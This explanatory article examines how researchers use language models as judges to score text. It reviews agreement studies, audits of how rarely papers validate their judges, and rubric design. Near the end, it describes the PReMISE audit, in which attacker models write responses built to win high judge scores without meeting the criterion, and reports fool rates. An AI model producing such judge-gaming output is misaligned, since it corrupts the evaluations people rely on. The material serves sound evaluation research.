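# Unvalidated LLM judges: how language models are used to score outputs without checking the rubric or the judge

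## What an LLM judge is and what it means for one to be reliable

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare pieces of text, usually text written by other language models. Researchers use LLM judges for tasks such as ranking chatbots, grading summaries and counting false statements. Setting one up takes little more than a paragraph of instructions and an account with a model provider. Researchers often write the instructions by feel, pick one familiar model (for a long time OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023), run it once over the outputs and report the average score. This procedure doesn't test whether the scores measure what the researcher wants to know. Whether they do depends on the instructions, the model and the task, all of which a researcher can check.

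### What goes into a judge call and what comes out

A judge call is a single request to the model containing the task the output was meant to perform, the output itself, a rubric (the written criteria and the scale), and sometimes a reference answer. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the call as *E* ← *P*(*x* ⊕ *C*), where *x* is the material to evaluate, *C* is the context around it (mostly the prompt template), ⊕ joins the two in some order, *P* is the model's probability distribution over possible replies, and *E* is the resulting evaluation. The score is generated text, and its probability depends on the whole prompt, so rewording the rubric or moving the answer within the prompt can shift it.

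Suppose a team wants to compare assistants that answer tenants' questions. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time:

> A tenant sent in the question below and received the answer below it. Rate how helpful the answer is from 1 to 5, where 1 means the tenant learns nothing useful and 5 means the tenant could act on it today. Give one sentence of reasoning, then the score on a line of its own.
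> Question: {question}
> Answer: {answer}

In pairwise judging, it sees two answers and chooses:

> A tenant sent in the question below. Which of the two answers would help the tenant more? Reply with "first", "second" or "tie" and nothing else.
> Question: {question}
> First answer: {answer 1}
> Second answer: {answer 2}

Scales range from yes or no to 0–100, and some pairwise prompts divide ties into "both good" and "both bad". Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows. Ten assistants make 45 pairs per question, while pointwise judging needs ten calls.

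A script then extracts the score or choice from the reply, but this step can fail. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, mark 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Only 180 replies yielded a full set of verdicts. The 30 failures all came from three of the fifteen questions, so dropping them changed what the test covered.

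### Why judges displaced word counts and many human raters

Before LLM judges, the standard automatic scores for generated text counted the words it shared with a human-written version. BLEU (2002) does this for machine translation. It calculates the share of the machine translation's single words that also occur in the human one, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the machine translation is too short. ROUGE is a similar family of scores for summaries.

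Two good translations of a sentence tend to share words, so counting shared words is a tolerable proxy for translation quality, but two good replies in a conversation may share none. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. The model's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0. On Twitter conversations, the best automatic score tested had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human ratings (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation). On technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no score had a detectable correlation. By contrast, the ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95.

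*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) gathered 284 such correlations from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU to weed out weak translation systems quickly, but not to evaluate other kinds of generated text or to score individual texts.

The alternative was to ask people, which is slow and costs money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid their raters $20 for every 20 questions. At that rate, one vote on every pairing of six chatbots over 80 questions costs $1,200, and a seventh chatbot adds $480. People switched to LLM judges, which need no reference text, respond to meaning as well as to shared words, and produce explanations on request. A researcher who wants to measure something else can edit the prompt.

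### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated runs, different raters, and changes in the order of the two answers being compared. Validity is how well the scores reflect the quality the researcher claims to measure.

The tenancy prompt above can produce the same score every time and still not measure what the team meant by "helpful". Suppose an answer clearly and politely tells the tenant to expect the deposit back by a legal deadline that the assistant made up. The tenant could act on it today, so the judge gives it a 5 on each of a hundred runs. If the team meant "helpful" to include "true", that score is wrong, and rerunning the judge or averaging its scores won't reveal the error.

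*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study of several language models working as a team. The study was meant to count falsehoods that the models asserted, but its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when one model was only reporting another's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored their labels in the original way, so a better model would not have helped. The miscounting also varied with the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

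*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a two-part test. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question alone, and change its verdict when an edit alters that quality. A judge that always gave the same verdict would pass the first part. The quality tested was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and three human annotators decided which edits changed that. With cut-offs set so that every judge passed the first part at least 90% of the time, seven judges kept their verdicts on an average of 94.5% of the harmless edits. All seven would have seemed sound on that part alone, but they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the quality. When the edit deleted a hedge, turning "may improve" into "improves", they did so 21% of the time. The seven were mostly small,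 cheap models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the changes, so a frontier model might well do better.

Statistics called "reliability" can be misleading about how accurate a judge is. Zhu computed one such coefficient, which measures how strongly the items on a checklist correlate with each other. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors, even though the judge was lenient and gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers. The coefficient mostly reflected how varied the answers were.

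Papers on LLM judges use "reliability" loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) makes "judgment validity" one of four components of reliability, and Gu and colleagues include agreement with human judgment in the term. Keeping reliability and validity separate is useful because repeatability is easy to test, while testing validity requires evidence from outside the judge.

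### Where the warrant came from

Most of the confidence in LLM judges dates back to 2023, especially to Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That figure applies only to the conditions they tested.

The researchers wrote the questions, a set of 80 two-turn prompts called MT-Bench, with ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. One prompt asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Their instructions were much like the judge's prompt. A second comparison used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website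 where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and pick the better reply.

Agreement here means the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. GPT-4 judged every pair twice with the order swapped, and the researchers recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted. They calculated agreement both with and without ties. The MT-Bench rows below are for the first turn; the second-turn results were much the same.

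| Who is compared | Ties included (chance 33%) | Ties left out (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

The well-known figure is in the right-hand column. Excluding ties reduced the number of MT-Bench votes from 1,343 to 859. The excluded votes, about a third of the total, include every comparison in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

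GPT-4 also appears to agree with people more than people agree with each other, partly because of how agreement is calculated. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, while a judge that votes A matches two of the three raters. Zheng and colleagues point this out and offer a fairer ceiling, the 90% rate at which an individual rater matched the majority of raters when ties were excluded. Agreement between GPT-4 and people also rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality, so a set of models that runs from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B contains many easy comparisons.

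The votes may also reward qualities other than correctness. Chen and colleagues fitted simple predictors to MT-Bench's human votes using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and the predictors matched 67.4% of the votes. Perhaps people really do prefer longer answers. Either way, a judge could get a good part of the way from 50% to 85% without considering whether an answer is right.

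The 2023 paper reported several faults in LLM judges. They showed position bias, usually favouring whichever answer came first. When two very similar answers were swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The paper also tested for a preference for longer answers, using 23 answers padded by repeating their lists in other words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9%. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to favour their own answers, giving them win rates 10 and 25 percentage points higher than human voters did, but the data were too limited to be sure. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. In one case it accepted a total of $295 for a pile of books, although it could work out the correct total of $280 when given the question alone. Showing it a reference answer reduced the failures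 to 3 in 20.

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the other much-cited source from that year, presents a method for grading summaries and dialogue. The researcher writes a task description and a criterion such as coherence, and the model expands these into a list of evaluation steps, then fills in a score from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts 10% on 2, 60% on 3 and 30% on 4, the summary gets 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. With GPT-4 as the judge, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of news summaries, against about 0.2 for ROUGE. That was the best result at the time, though a smaller model trained specifically for evaluation had already reached 0.474. G-Eval also gave summaries by GPT-3.5 higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even when human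 judges had preferred the writers' summaries.

Both results describe models that have long been superseded, but researchers still cite them to justify using LLM judges. Within weeks of the paper by Zheng and colleagues, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) was publishing GPT-4's grades as a metric "proposed and validated" there. That was fair for MT-Bench, but later work applied the claim more widely. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) cites the same agreement result as grounds for having GPT-4 rate AI therapists on empathy, coherence and guidance. Its researchers also hired two psychotherapists, so they were not relying on the citation alone, but none of MT-Bench's eight categories resembles therapy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study largely neglected safety. They expected that changing the prompt would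 be enough to extend the method to honesty and harmlessness, but they did not test this.

Early evidence suggested that a judge's agreement with humans on one task might not carry over to another. *JudgeBench* (2024) gave judges pairs in which one answer was objectively correct, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, picked the right one about 57% of the time. Today's models are far stronger, so the figure doesn't indicate how a current judge would do, but it does show how much worse a judge could do on a different task within a year or so of the 80% result. BLEU's agreement with humans had varied earlier too. At an annual translation contest that always used news text, its correlation with human rankings of English-to-German systems was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013, and Reiter concluded that it was hard to predict whether the metric would work in a new setting.

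An LLM judge may transfer to new tasks better than a word count did. Still, people usually justify trusting a judge on their own task by citing a strong model that agreed with human raters on another task, and the model, the rubric, the outputs and the raters often all differ between the two.

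## The usual workflow and how often the judge is checked

### From a draft prompt to a reported score

Citing someone else's agreement result is usually the last step of a longer routine. If the tenancy team wants to know which of its two assistants is more helpful, it can finish the routine in an afternoon, and at each step it assumes something it could have tested.

The team begins by writing a prompt that asks for a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 but says little about what "helpful" means, so the team is assuming that the model will interpret the word as they do. Prompts like this appear in leading journals too. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 tasks in which social scientists used a language model as a measuring instrument, mostly to label text. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it.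 One prompt asked whether a post was offensive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but didn't define "offensive". Human coders given the same vague instruction may at least share training or discuss the hard cases, but nobody can trace where the model's interpretation came from.

Next the team tries the prompt on a few answers and rewrites it until the scores look right. This is a weak check. A judge that is wrong about one answer in five will still score all of ten randomly chosen answers correctly about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). In practice the check is even weaker, because the team rewrote the prompt to fix those particular answers, so their scores are little evidence of how well the judge will score the other thousand. Desai and colleagues found informal trial and error in nine of their 50 tasks, although in those cases the researchers were at least comparing the model's output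 with reference labels, such as human annotations.

Then the team picks a model it already uses, assuming that a model with a good general reputation can apply this rubric to these answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, write that researchers typically choose the prompt, the scale and the model "intuitively", and the pattern of choices suggests habit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 medical studies that appeared up to February 2026. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of them, and the most common judge model was GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old by then.

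The team scores everything in one run, although a second run may give noticeably different results. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of multilingual papers, describes how Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven replies to each prompt five times, shuffling their order. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked replies got the same rank all five times. Some calls also produce no usable score, and the script has to handle them somehow. Desai and colleagues found that only four of the 27 papers they examined explained how the researchers got a number or category out of the model's reply. One group discarded posts that had triggered a content filter, and another kept asking until the model gave a number. If the posts that trigger a filter are the nastiest ones, discarding them makes the collection look milder than it is.

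When the team averages the scores, or counts how often one assistant beats the other, it assumes the judge's errors are small or affect both assistants equally. If the judge overlooks invented legal deadlines and one assistant invents more of them, the average is biased toward the worse assistant, and adding more questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Finally, the team writes up the result and cites earlier work to justify the judge, assuming that agreement measured elsewhere applies to its own task. The multilingual review describes two examples. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated MT-Bench, the English test on which Zheng and colleagues had checked GPT-4, into Arabic and had GPT-4 grade the answers. They justified the judge by citing its agreement of about 85% with humans in English, and did not compare any of the Arabic grades with human grades. Duwal and colleagues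 (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing work on how well leading models handle many languages.

Any of these assumptions may be true in a particular project, but the finished paper looks the same either way.

### How many papers compare the judge with people

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG, or natural language generation, is the production of text by computer). They collected 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight models read the full text of each paper and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the researchers had used an LLM judge and whether people had evaluated the outputs. The majority answer stood unless a fourth model, which reread the papers on text generation, corrected it. They then kept the 3,334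 papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended text as their output, such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. They left out tasks like code generation, where running the output can show whether it is right.

Less than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation meanwhile fell from 51% to 43%, so LLM judges were more common than human evaluation for the first time.

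Over the whole period, 679 papers used a judge. In 254 of them (37.4%), the researchers compared the judge's ratings with human ones. Another 179 had human ratings that the researchers didn't compare with the judge's, and the remaining 246 had no human ratings.

In 76.3% of the 179, the judge and the human raters scored at least one criterion in common. If both also scored some of the same outputs, the researchers could have calculated a correlation without collecting more data.

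When researchers did compare judges with people, the results were mixed. Yang and colleagues had people extract the numbers from 70 papers. Judges correlated moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower, with a wide spread. A paper that validates its judge only on overall quality, where agreement is higher, therefore hasn't shown that its separate coherence scores are reliable.

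Yang and colleagues also give the 254 as a share of all 3,334 papers, "fewer than 8%". Vaugrante and Hagendorff mistakenly cite this as the share "of studies employing an LLM judge" that validate the judge against human judgment. That share is 37.4%, almost five times as high. The denominator of the 8% includes 2,655 papers that had no judge to check, many of them written before anyone used one. Even if every paper with a judge had validated it, the figure would have been only 20%. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract by Yang and colleagues gives the 8% straight after a remark about the growth of LLM judges and doesn't say which papers it is a share of. The 2025 figures are better for a short summary. That year, 46% of papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so about 35% of the papers with a judge validated it.

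Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers, so they checked the models' results against 110 papers that researchers annotated by hand. In that sample, the models caught every paper that used a judge, but about 16% of the papers they flagged didn't use one. One source of confusion is that some older metrics are also trained models that output a score. If 16% of the 679 flagged papers were false alarms, and none of those were among the 254 counted as validating their judge, the true share of judge users who validated would be about 45%.

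A second check covered the comparisons. Nine researchers read 90 papers and agreed with the model's answer on 80. The published counts imply that the model wrongly credited six papers with a comparison and missed four. The sample contained far more papers marked "yes" than "no", so the misses matter more than their number suggests. If the same error rates hold for all 433 papers, about 273 made a comparison, or 40% of judge users. That estimate rests on only 18 papers marked "no". The human readers also found the question hard, and two people reading the same paper gave the same answer only 75.6% of the time.

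Yang and colleagues probably missed some validation because they looked for comparisons only in papers with their own human evaluation. A team that tested its judge on someone else's published human ratings could have been counted as not validating it. They also counted a paper as validating its judge however badly the judge performed. Their sample of four conferences excludes the large machine learning conferences and everything that companies publish themselves. Allowing for the errors that can be estimated, somewhere between a third and a half of the papers in the sample compared their judge with people.

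### Counts from other fields

The multilingual review's figure initially looks more favourable. The review covers 33 papers in which a model judged text in languages other than English, or in several languages. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings or other reference labels in at least one language. In two, they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in eight they didn't check it at all.

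But some of the 23 checks missed the cases where the judge was most likely to fail. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where ratings were available and a judge is least likely to fail. Of the eight papers with no check, three used a judge on text in languages with little training data, where there is good reason to expect it to do poorly. Watts and colleagues (2024), who did check, found that GPT-4's agreement with people on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

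The review's tables also show a narrow choice of judges. GPT models appear in 26 of the 33 papers. Fifteen papers rely on a single model family, which is GPT in ten of them. Three of those ten have no check of any kind. They are the two Arabic papers by Boughorbel and colleagues and the Nepali one. In a fourth, by Devine, the only check was repeating the ranking, which gave unstable results.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used an LLM judge. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the rest was three. GPT models were the only judges in 27 studies. Fewer studies tested the judge for known faults than compared it with people. Three tested for position bias, one for a preference for longer answers, and none for whether the judge's scores stay stable over time.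 40% of the studies didn't publish their prompt templates, so nobody else could run those tests afterwards.

Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers from eight flagship social science journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept. Most of the material was human writing, such as social media posts and headlines, rather than model output, but the researchers faced the same choices. The 27 papers included 50 measurement tasks. Eight of these, spread across six papers, had no reported validation, and five of the eight were used in the paper's main analysis. One paper used a model to label headlines for four concepts and validated only the labels for the concept that mattered most to its argument.

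The quality of the other checks varied. In 30 tasks, researchers compared the language model's output with human labels or survey answers. In 16 tasks, some of which also used human labels, they compared it with the output of another program, such as a tool that counts emotional words, often without testing that program on their material either. One human-labelled sample contained 50 of 68,000 posts. If 1% of the posts belong to a category, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, in which case researchers can't use it to test whether the model recognises that category.

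*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examines the evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a flight. Of the 55 papers it surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic, which measures how much raters agree beyond what their label frequencies alone would produce. Without that correction, a high agreement rate can mean very little. If 95% of an agent's runs succeed, a judge that marks every run a success agrees with an accurate human 95% of the time but detects none of the failures.

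The count of 26 is fairly reliable, since three language models coded the same papers independently and largely agreed with Caban. The survey's more dramatic figure, that 80% of the papers misuse or omit such statistics, is less reliable. The four coders' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% because deciding whether a statistic suits a study takes judgment.

Even the figure of 26 is not a count of papers with unchecked LLM judges. Caban chose the papers by hand, partly to illustrate known kinds of failure. Five of the 55 contain no ratings at all, and several of the 26 describe benchmarks like SWE-bench, which has no LLM judge to check because it runs software tests on the agent's code.

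The counts look inconsistent until they are set beside what each one treated as a check.

| Material | What counted as a check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation papers that use a judge | Comparison with human ratings in the same paper | 425 of 679 (63%) |
| Agent evaluation papers | A chance-corrected agreement statistic | 26 of 55 (47%) |
| Multilingual judge papers | Comparison with human or reference labels in at least one language | 10 of 33 (30%) |
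| Healthcare judge studies | Any involvement of human experts | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| Social science measurement tasks | Any reported evidence of validity | 8 of 50 (16%) |

A looser definition gives a lower share, but the search method probably matters too. The multilingual review searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge mentioned in the abstract is likely to be part of the paper's contribution, and so to have been tested. Yang and colleagues searched full texts, which also finds papers where the judge is a routine tool mentioned only briefly in the methods section. The ad hoc workflow is most likely in these papers, so the 63% is the better guide to ordinary practice, at least in language processing.

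### Why the practice persists

Researchers most often say they use LLM judges to save money and time. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, a study of judges in medicine, calls expert review the reference standard but notes that it can't keep up with the volume of text produced during model development, and that a judge costs a fraction as much. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which tested a judge on patients' questions about surgery, adds that a judge is fast and applies the same criteria throughout. Thorough human labelling takes a lot of work. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 10 or 15 people rate each of 1,200 sentences to compare judge designs, for a total of 15,000 ratings. In languages with few speakers online, qualified raters may be hard to find even when there is money to pay them.

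These are good reasons to use a judge, but they don't explain why so many researchers leave it unchecked, since a check needs only a sample. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark with three LLM judges, had five experts relabel a sample of each judge's decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which also relies on three judges, used the first author and three unpaid volunteers as human raters, along with two language models. In 179 papers, the researchers had already collected human ratings, so cost can't explain why they didn't check the judge.

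Precedent also helps explain why judges go unchecked. Desai and colleagues found that researchers defend their prompts in three main ways: they follow guidelines written for human annotators, reuse a prompt or strategy from earlier papers, or try a few versions and keep the best. Because there is little general guidance, it is sensible for a newcomer to copy a published method, but this also means that later teams cite an unvalidated judge in a respected journal to justify their own. The 27 social science papers are among the first of their kind in those journals, and Desai and colleagues expect later researchers to treat them as models.

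Reviewers don't seem to expect validation, though the evidence is indirect because none of these audits asked them. The 425 papers without a comparison passed review at established conferences, and the six social science papers passed review at flagship journals. Desai and colleagues want journals to require details of a language model's prompt and validation, just as journals expect survey researchers to report their questions and sampling, which suggests that journals don't generally require those details yet. Caban notes that even a paper written to make LLM judges more reliable reports the judge's agreement with people as plain accuracy, with no correction for chance. Caban takes this as a convention of the field rather than one team's oversight, which seems right. Researchers have little incentive to spend a week validating a judge, because they get little credit for it and may find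 that the judge doesn't work.

Researchers who rely on judges can also argue that judges often pass when someone checks them. Li, Li and colleagues often found moderate to strong agreement in the medical studies that reported a comparison with people, though it varied a good deal by task. The judge of surgical questions came close to the physicians' results. In the benchmark on scientific laws, all three judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested recent models and concluded that judges are "broadly trustworthy in aggregate", though the choice of model and prompt can matter.

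Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite MedHELM, a medical benchmark on which a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians at 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. On a task like that, a team could spend a lot on expert labels and still get a reference about as noisy as the judge.

Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and conference, so researchers have not simply replaced people with models. A team that uses a judge to discard obviously broken outputs during development can also tolerate errors that would be serious in a paper's main result.

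This defence is partly right. A capable model with a clear rubric is quite often a good enough judge on an ordinary task, and it's reasonable for a researcher to bet on that. But the favourable results come from teams that checked their judge and published the result. Some of them probably found that their first judge was bad and rewrote the prompt or changed the model before publishing, and others may have dropped the judge. The published agreement figures therefore describe judges that passed testing, and probably overstate how well untested judges would do.

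## Writing a rubric and testing it

### What a one-line prompt leaves open

Suppose the tenancy team begins with the shortest rubric that will produce a number: "Rate the quality of this answer from 1 to 5." A tenant who moved out five weeks ago asks how to get a deposit back, and one of the assistants replies:

> I'm sorry you're dealing with this. I suggest writing to your landlord today to ask for the full deposit and keeping a copy of the letter. The law gave them 30 days to pay, so you can also file a small claims case now.

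The law where this tenant lives gives landlords 45 days. Two people could both read the prompt correctly and still score the answer differently. Someone who takes "quality" to mean clear, kind and practical could reasonably give it a 4. Someone who takes it to mean safe to act on could give it a 2, because the tenant may pay a court fee to file a claim ten days too early.

How a judge interprets the rubric can decide which assistant wins. Suppose one assistant always writes well but gets the law wrong in 40% of its answers, while its rival writes stiffly but is always right. A judge that scores for style might give the first assistant 4 every time and the rival 3. A judge that scores for safety might give 2 to a wrong answer and 4 to a right one, so the first assistant would average 3.2 and the rival 4.

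The one-line rubric has four gaps. It doesn't define "quality". It doesn't describe the scale points, so the judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. It combines accuracy, tone and usefulness into one number, so a low score doesn't show what was wrong. And it has no rule for partial success, such as a response that gives good advice about the letter but the wrong deadline.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics, which ask whether an output meets each of a list of small requirements. An atomic version of the team's rubric might read:

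> You will see a tenant's question, an answer and a summary of the local law. For each criterion, quote the words you relied on, then write "met" or "not met".
>
> 1. Law: every deadline, amount and right in the answer agrees with the summary. One disagreement means "not met". Ignore legal points that the summary doesn't cover.
> 2. Next step: the answer names something the tenant can do now and says whom to contact or what to send. "Seek advice" alone means "not met".
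> 3. Coverage: the answer deals with everything the tenant asked. If it deals with only part, write "not met" and list what is missing.
> 4. Plain language: the answer explains any legal term that a tenant might not know.

The reply about the deposit now fails criterion 1 and probably meets the other three, though a judge could question whether "small claims" needs explaining. If the team averages the verdicts, the reply gets 75%, which hides the mistake the team most wants to catch. So the rubric also needs a rule for combining verdicts, such as failing any answer that contains a legal error.

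Writing out the criteria also forces the team to make decisions it could previously avoid. A judge that ignores legal points outside the summary will pass some invented rules, but one that fails them will penalize true statements that the summary omits. Reasonable people may choose differently, and rewording the criteria won't settle the choice.

### Why criteria shift as people read outputs

The team is unlikely to get this rubric right before reading any answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to build checks for a model that picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, generated candidate checks as code or judge prompts, and then kept the checks that best matched each practitioner's own good or bad grades.

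Grading changed what the practitioners wanted. Five of the nine asked for new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

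Sometimes participants used the same criterion but meant different things by it. Everyone had a rule against hashtags. For a tweet containing #Nike, one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the # sign. Both got the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. The model in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long obsolete, and nine volunteers are too few to show how common drift is. But the volunteers' own standards changed, so there is little reason to expect better models to prevent this.

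The team should read a sample of answers, revise the rubric until it needs no more changes, and freeze it before scoring the test set. One participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. If a kind of failure occurs in 5% of answers, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including it, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. The sampled answers should stay out of the test set, because the team has fitted the rubric to them.

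A new kind of failure may still turn up during the final scoring. If the team changes the rubric halfway through, it judges early and late answers by different standards. If it already knows which assistant is ahead, the change may also unintentionally bias the result. The team can instead report the new failure separately, or change the rubric, rescore everything and check the new version against fresh human labels.

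### Testing the rubric as an instrument

A frozen rubric can still be a bad one. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge and the rubric together as the measuring instrument, since the same model with two different rubrics is in effect two judges. Its audit first checks the rubric's structure. Three models vote on whether each criterion measures one behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, can be checked from the prompt and response, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and makes clear when it applies. A criterion such as "quality" would fail most of these checks. A person could do the same checks on a short rubric in a few minutes.

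The reliability test has three judge models score the same 500 pairs of answers. One of them repeats the scoring five times, and again with five paraphrases of each criterion. The test of fit with preferences measures how often a judge using the rubric picks the answer that the original raters preferred.

The last part tests whether a response can earn a high score while missing the point. For each criterion, an attacker model writes 500 responses designed to do this, and the judge scores them from 0 to 10. A verifier model that can't see the scores then decides which responses are cheating. The researchers calculate:

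verified fool rate = (attacks that score 7 or more and that the verifier labels as cheating) ÷ (all attacks)

Roy and colleagues applied the audit to rubrics from their own method and five earlier automatic ones (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and AgentEval), using four datasets of preferences between pairs of answers. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A pair counts as flipped if any of the five repeat runs disagreed with the majority.

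| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Pairs flipped on reruns | Verified fool rate | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 38% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 14% | 30% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 26% | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 35% | 44% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 28% | 33% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, first version | 0.53 | 26% | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, edited to resist attacks | 0.52 | 27% | 36% | 64.9% |
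| PReMISE, criteria selected by preference | 0.50 | 24% | 43% | 68.6% |

No rubric was best at everything, and agreement among judges was a poor predictor of robustness to attacks. Judges using the Inverse CAI rubric agreed with each other about as well as judges using the AgentEval rubric, but attacks succeeded 52% of the time against Inverse CAI and 33% against AgentEval.

A rubric can have a low fool rate because its criteria are very narrow or very broad, so a low rate isn't always a strength either. Auto-Rubric's criteria are so narrow that on one collection they applied to only 3% of prompts, which leaves little to attack. AgentEval's criteria are helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance, which are so broad that it's hard to show that a response violates them. A specific criterion, such as basing every claim on evidence, is easier to attack, for example with a response full of citations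 that don't support its claims.

Roy and colleagues add short clauses to the criteria to resist attacks. For a criterion that scores factual accuracy from 1 to 5, the clause might cap the score at 2 for any response with a verifiably false claim. For one that rewards clear structure, it might say to ignore headings that add no content. Such clauses cut the fool rate from 46% to 36% and barely changed agreement. Both rates are rough. In a check against three human annotators on 42 responses, the verifier labelled 22 as cheating, 16 of them correctly, and missed three others. The drop is better evidence than either rate because the same verifier produced both.

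The results on preferences are less encouraging. Keeping only the criteria that agreed with the recorded preferences raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. But the judges that Roy and colleagues tested averaged 68.7% with no rubric and 68.5% with the improved one, excluding one set-up in which the judge often refused the prompt format. The selection therefore mostly recovered accuracy that the first version of the rubric had lost. Most of that loss was on UltraFeedback, which records an AI model's preferences rather than people's.

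A strong model can already predict fairly well which answer people will generally like, so for that purpose the informal researcher's four broad words do about as well as twenty careful criteria. But without a written criterion, the model can't infer that the tenancy team cares more about deadlines than about tone. A written criterion also shows readers what the score was meant to measure, even when it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

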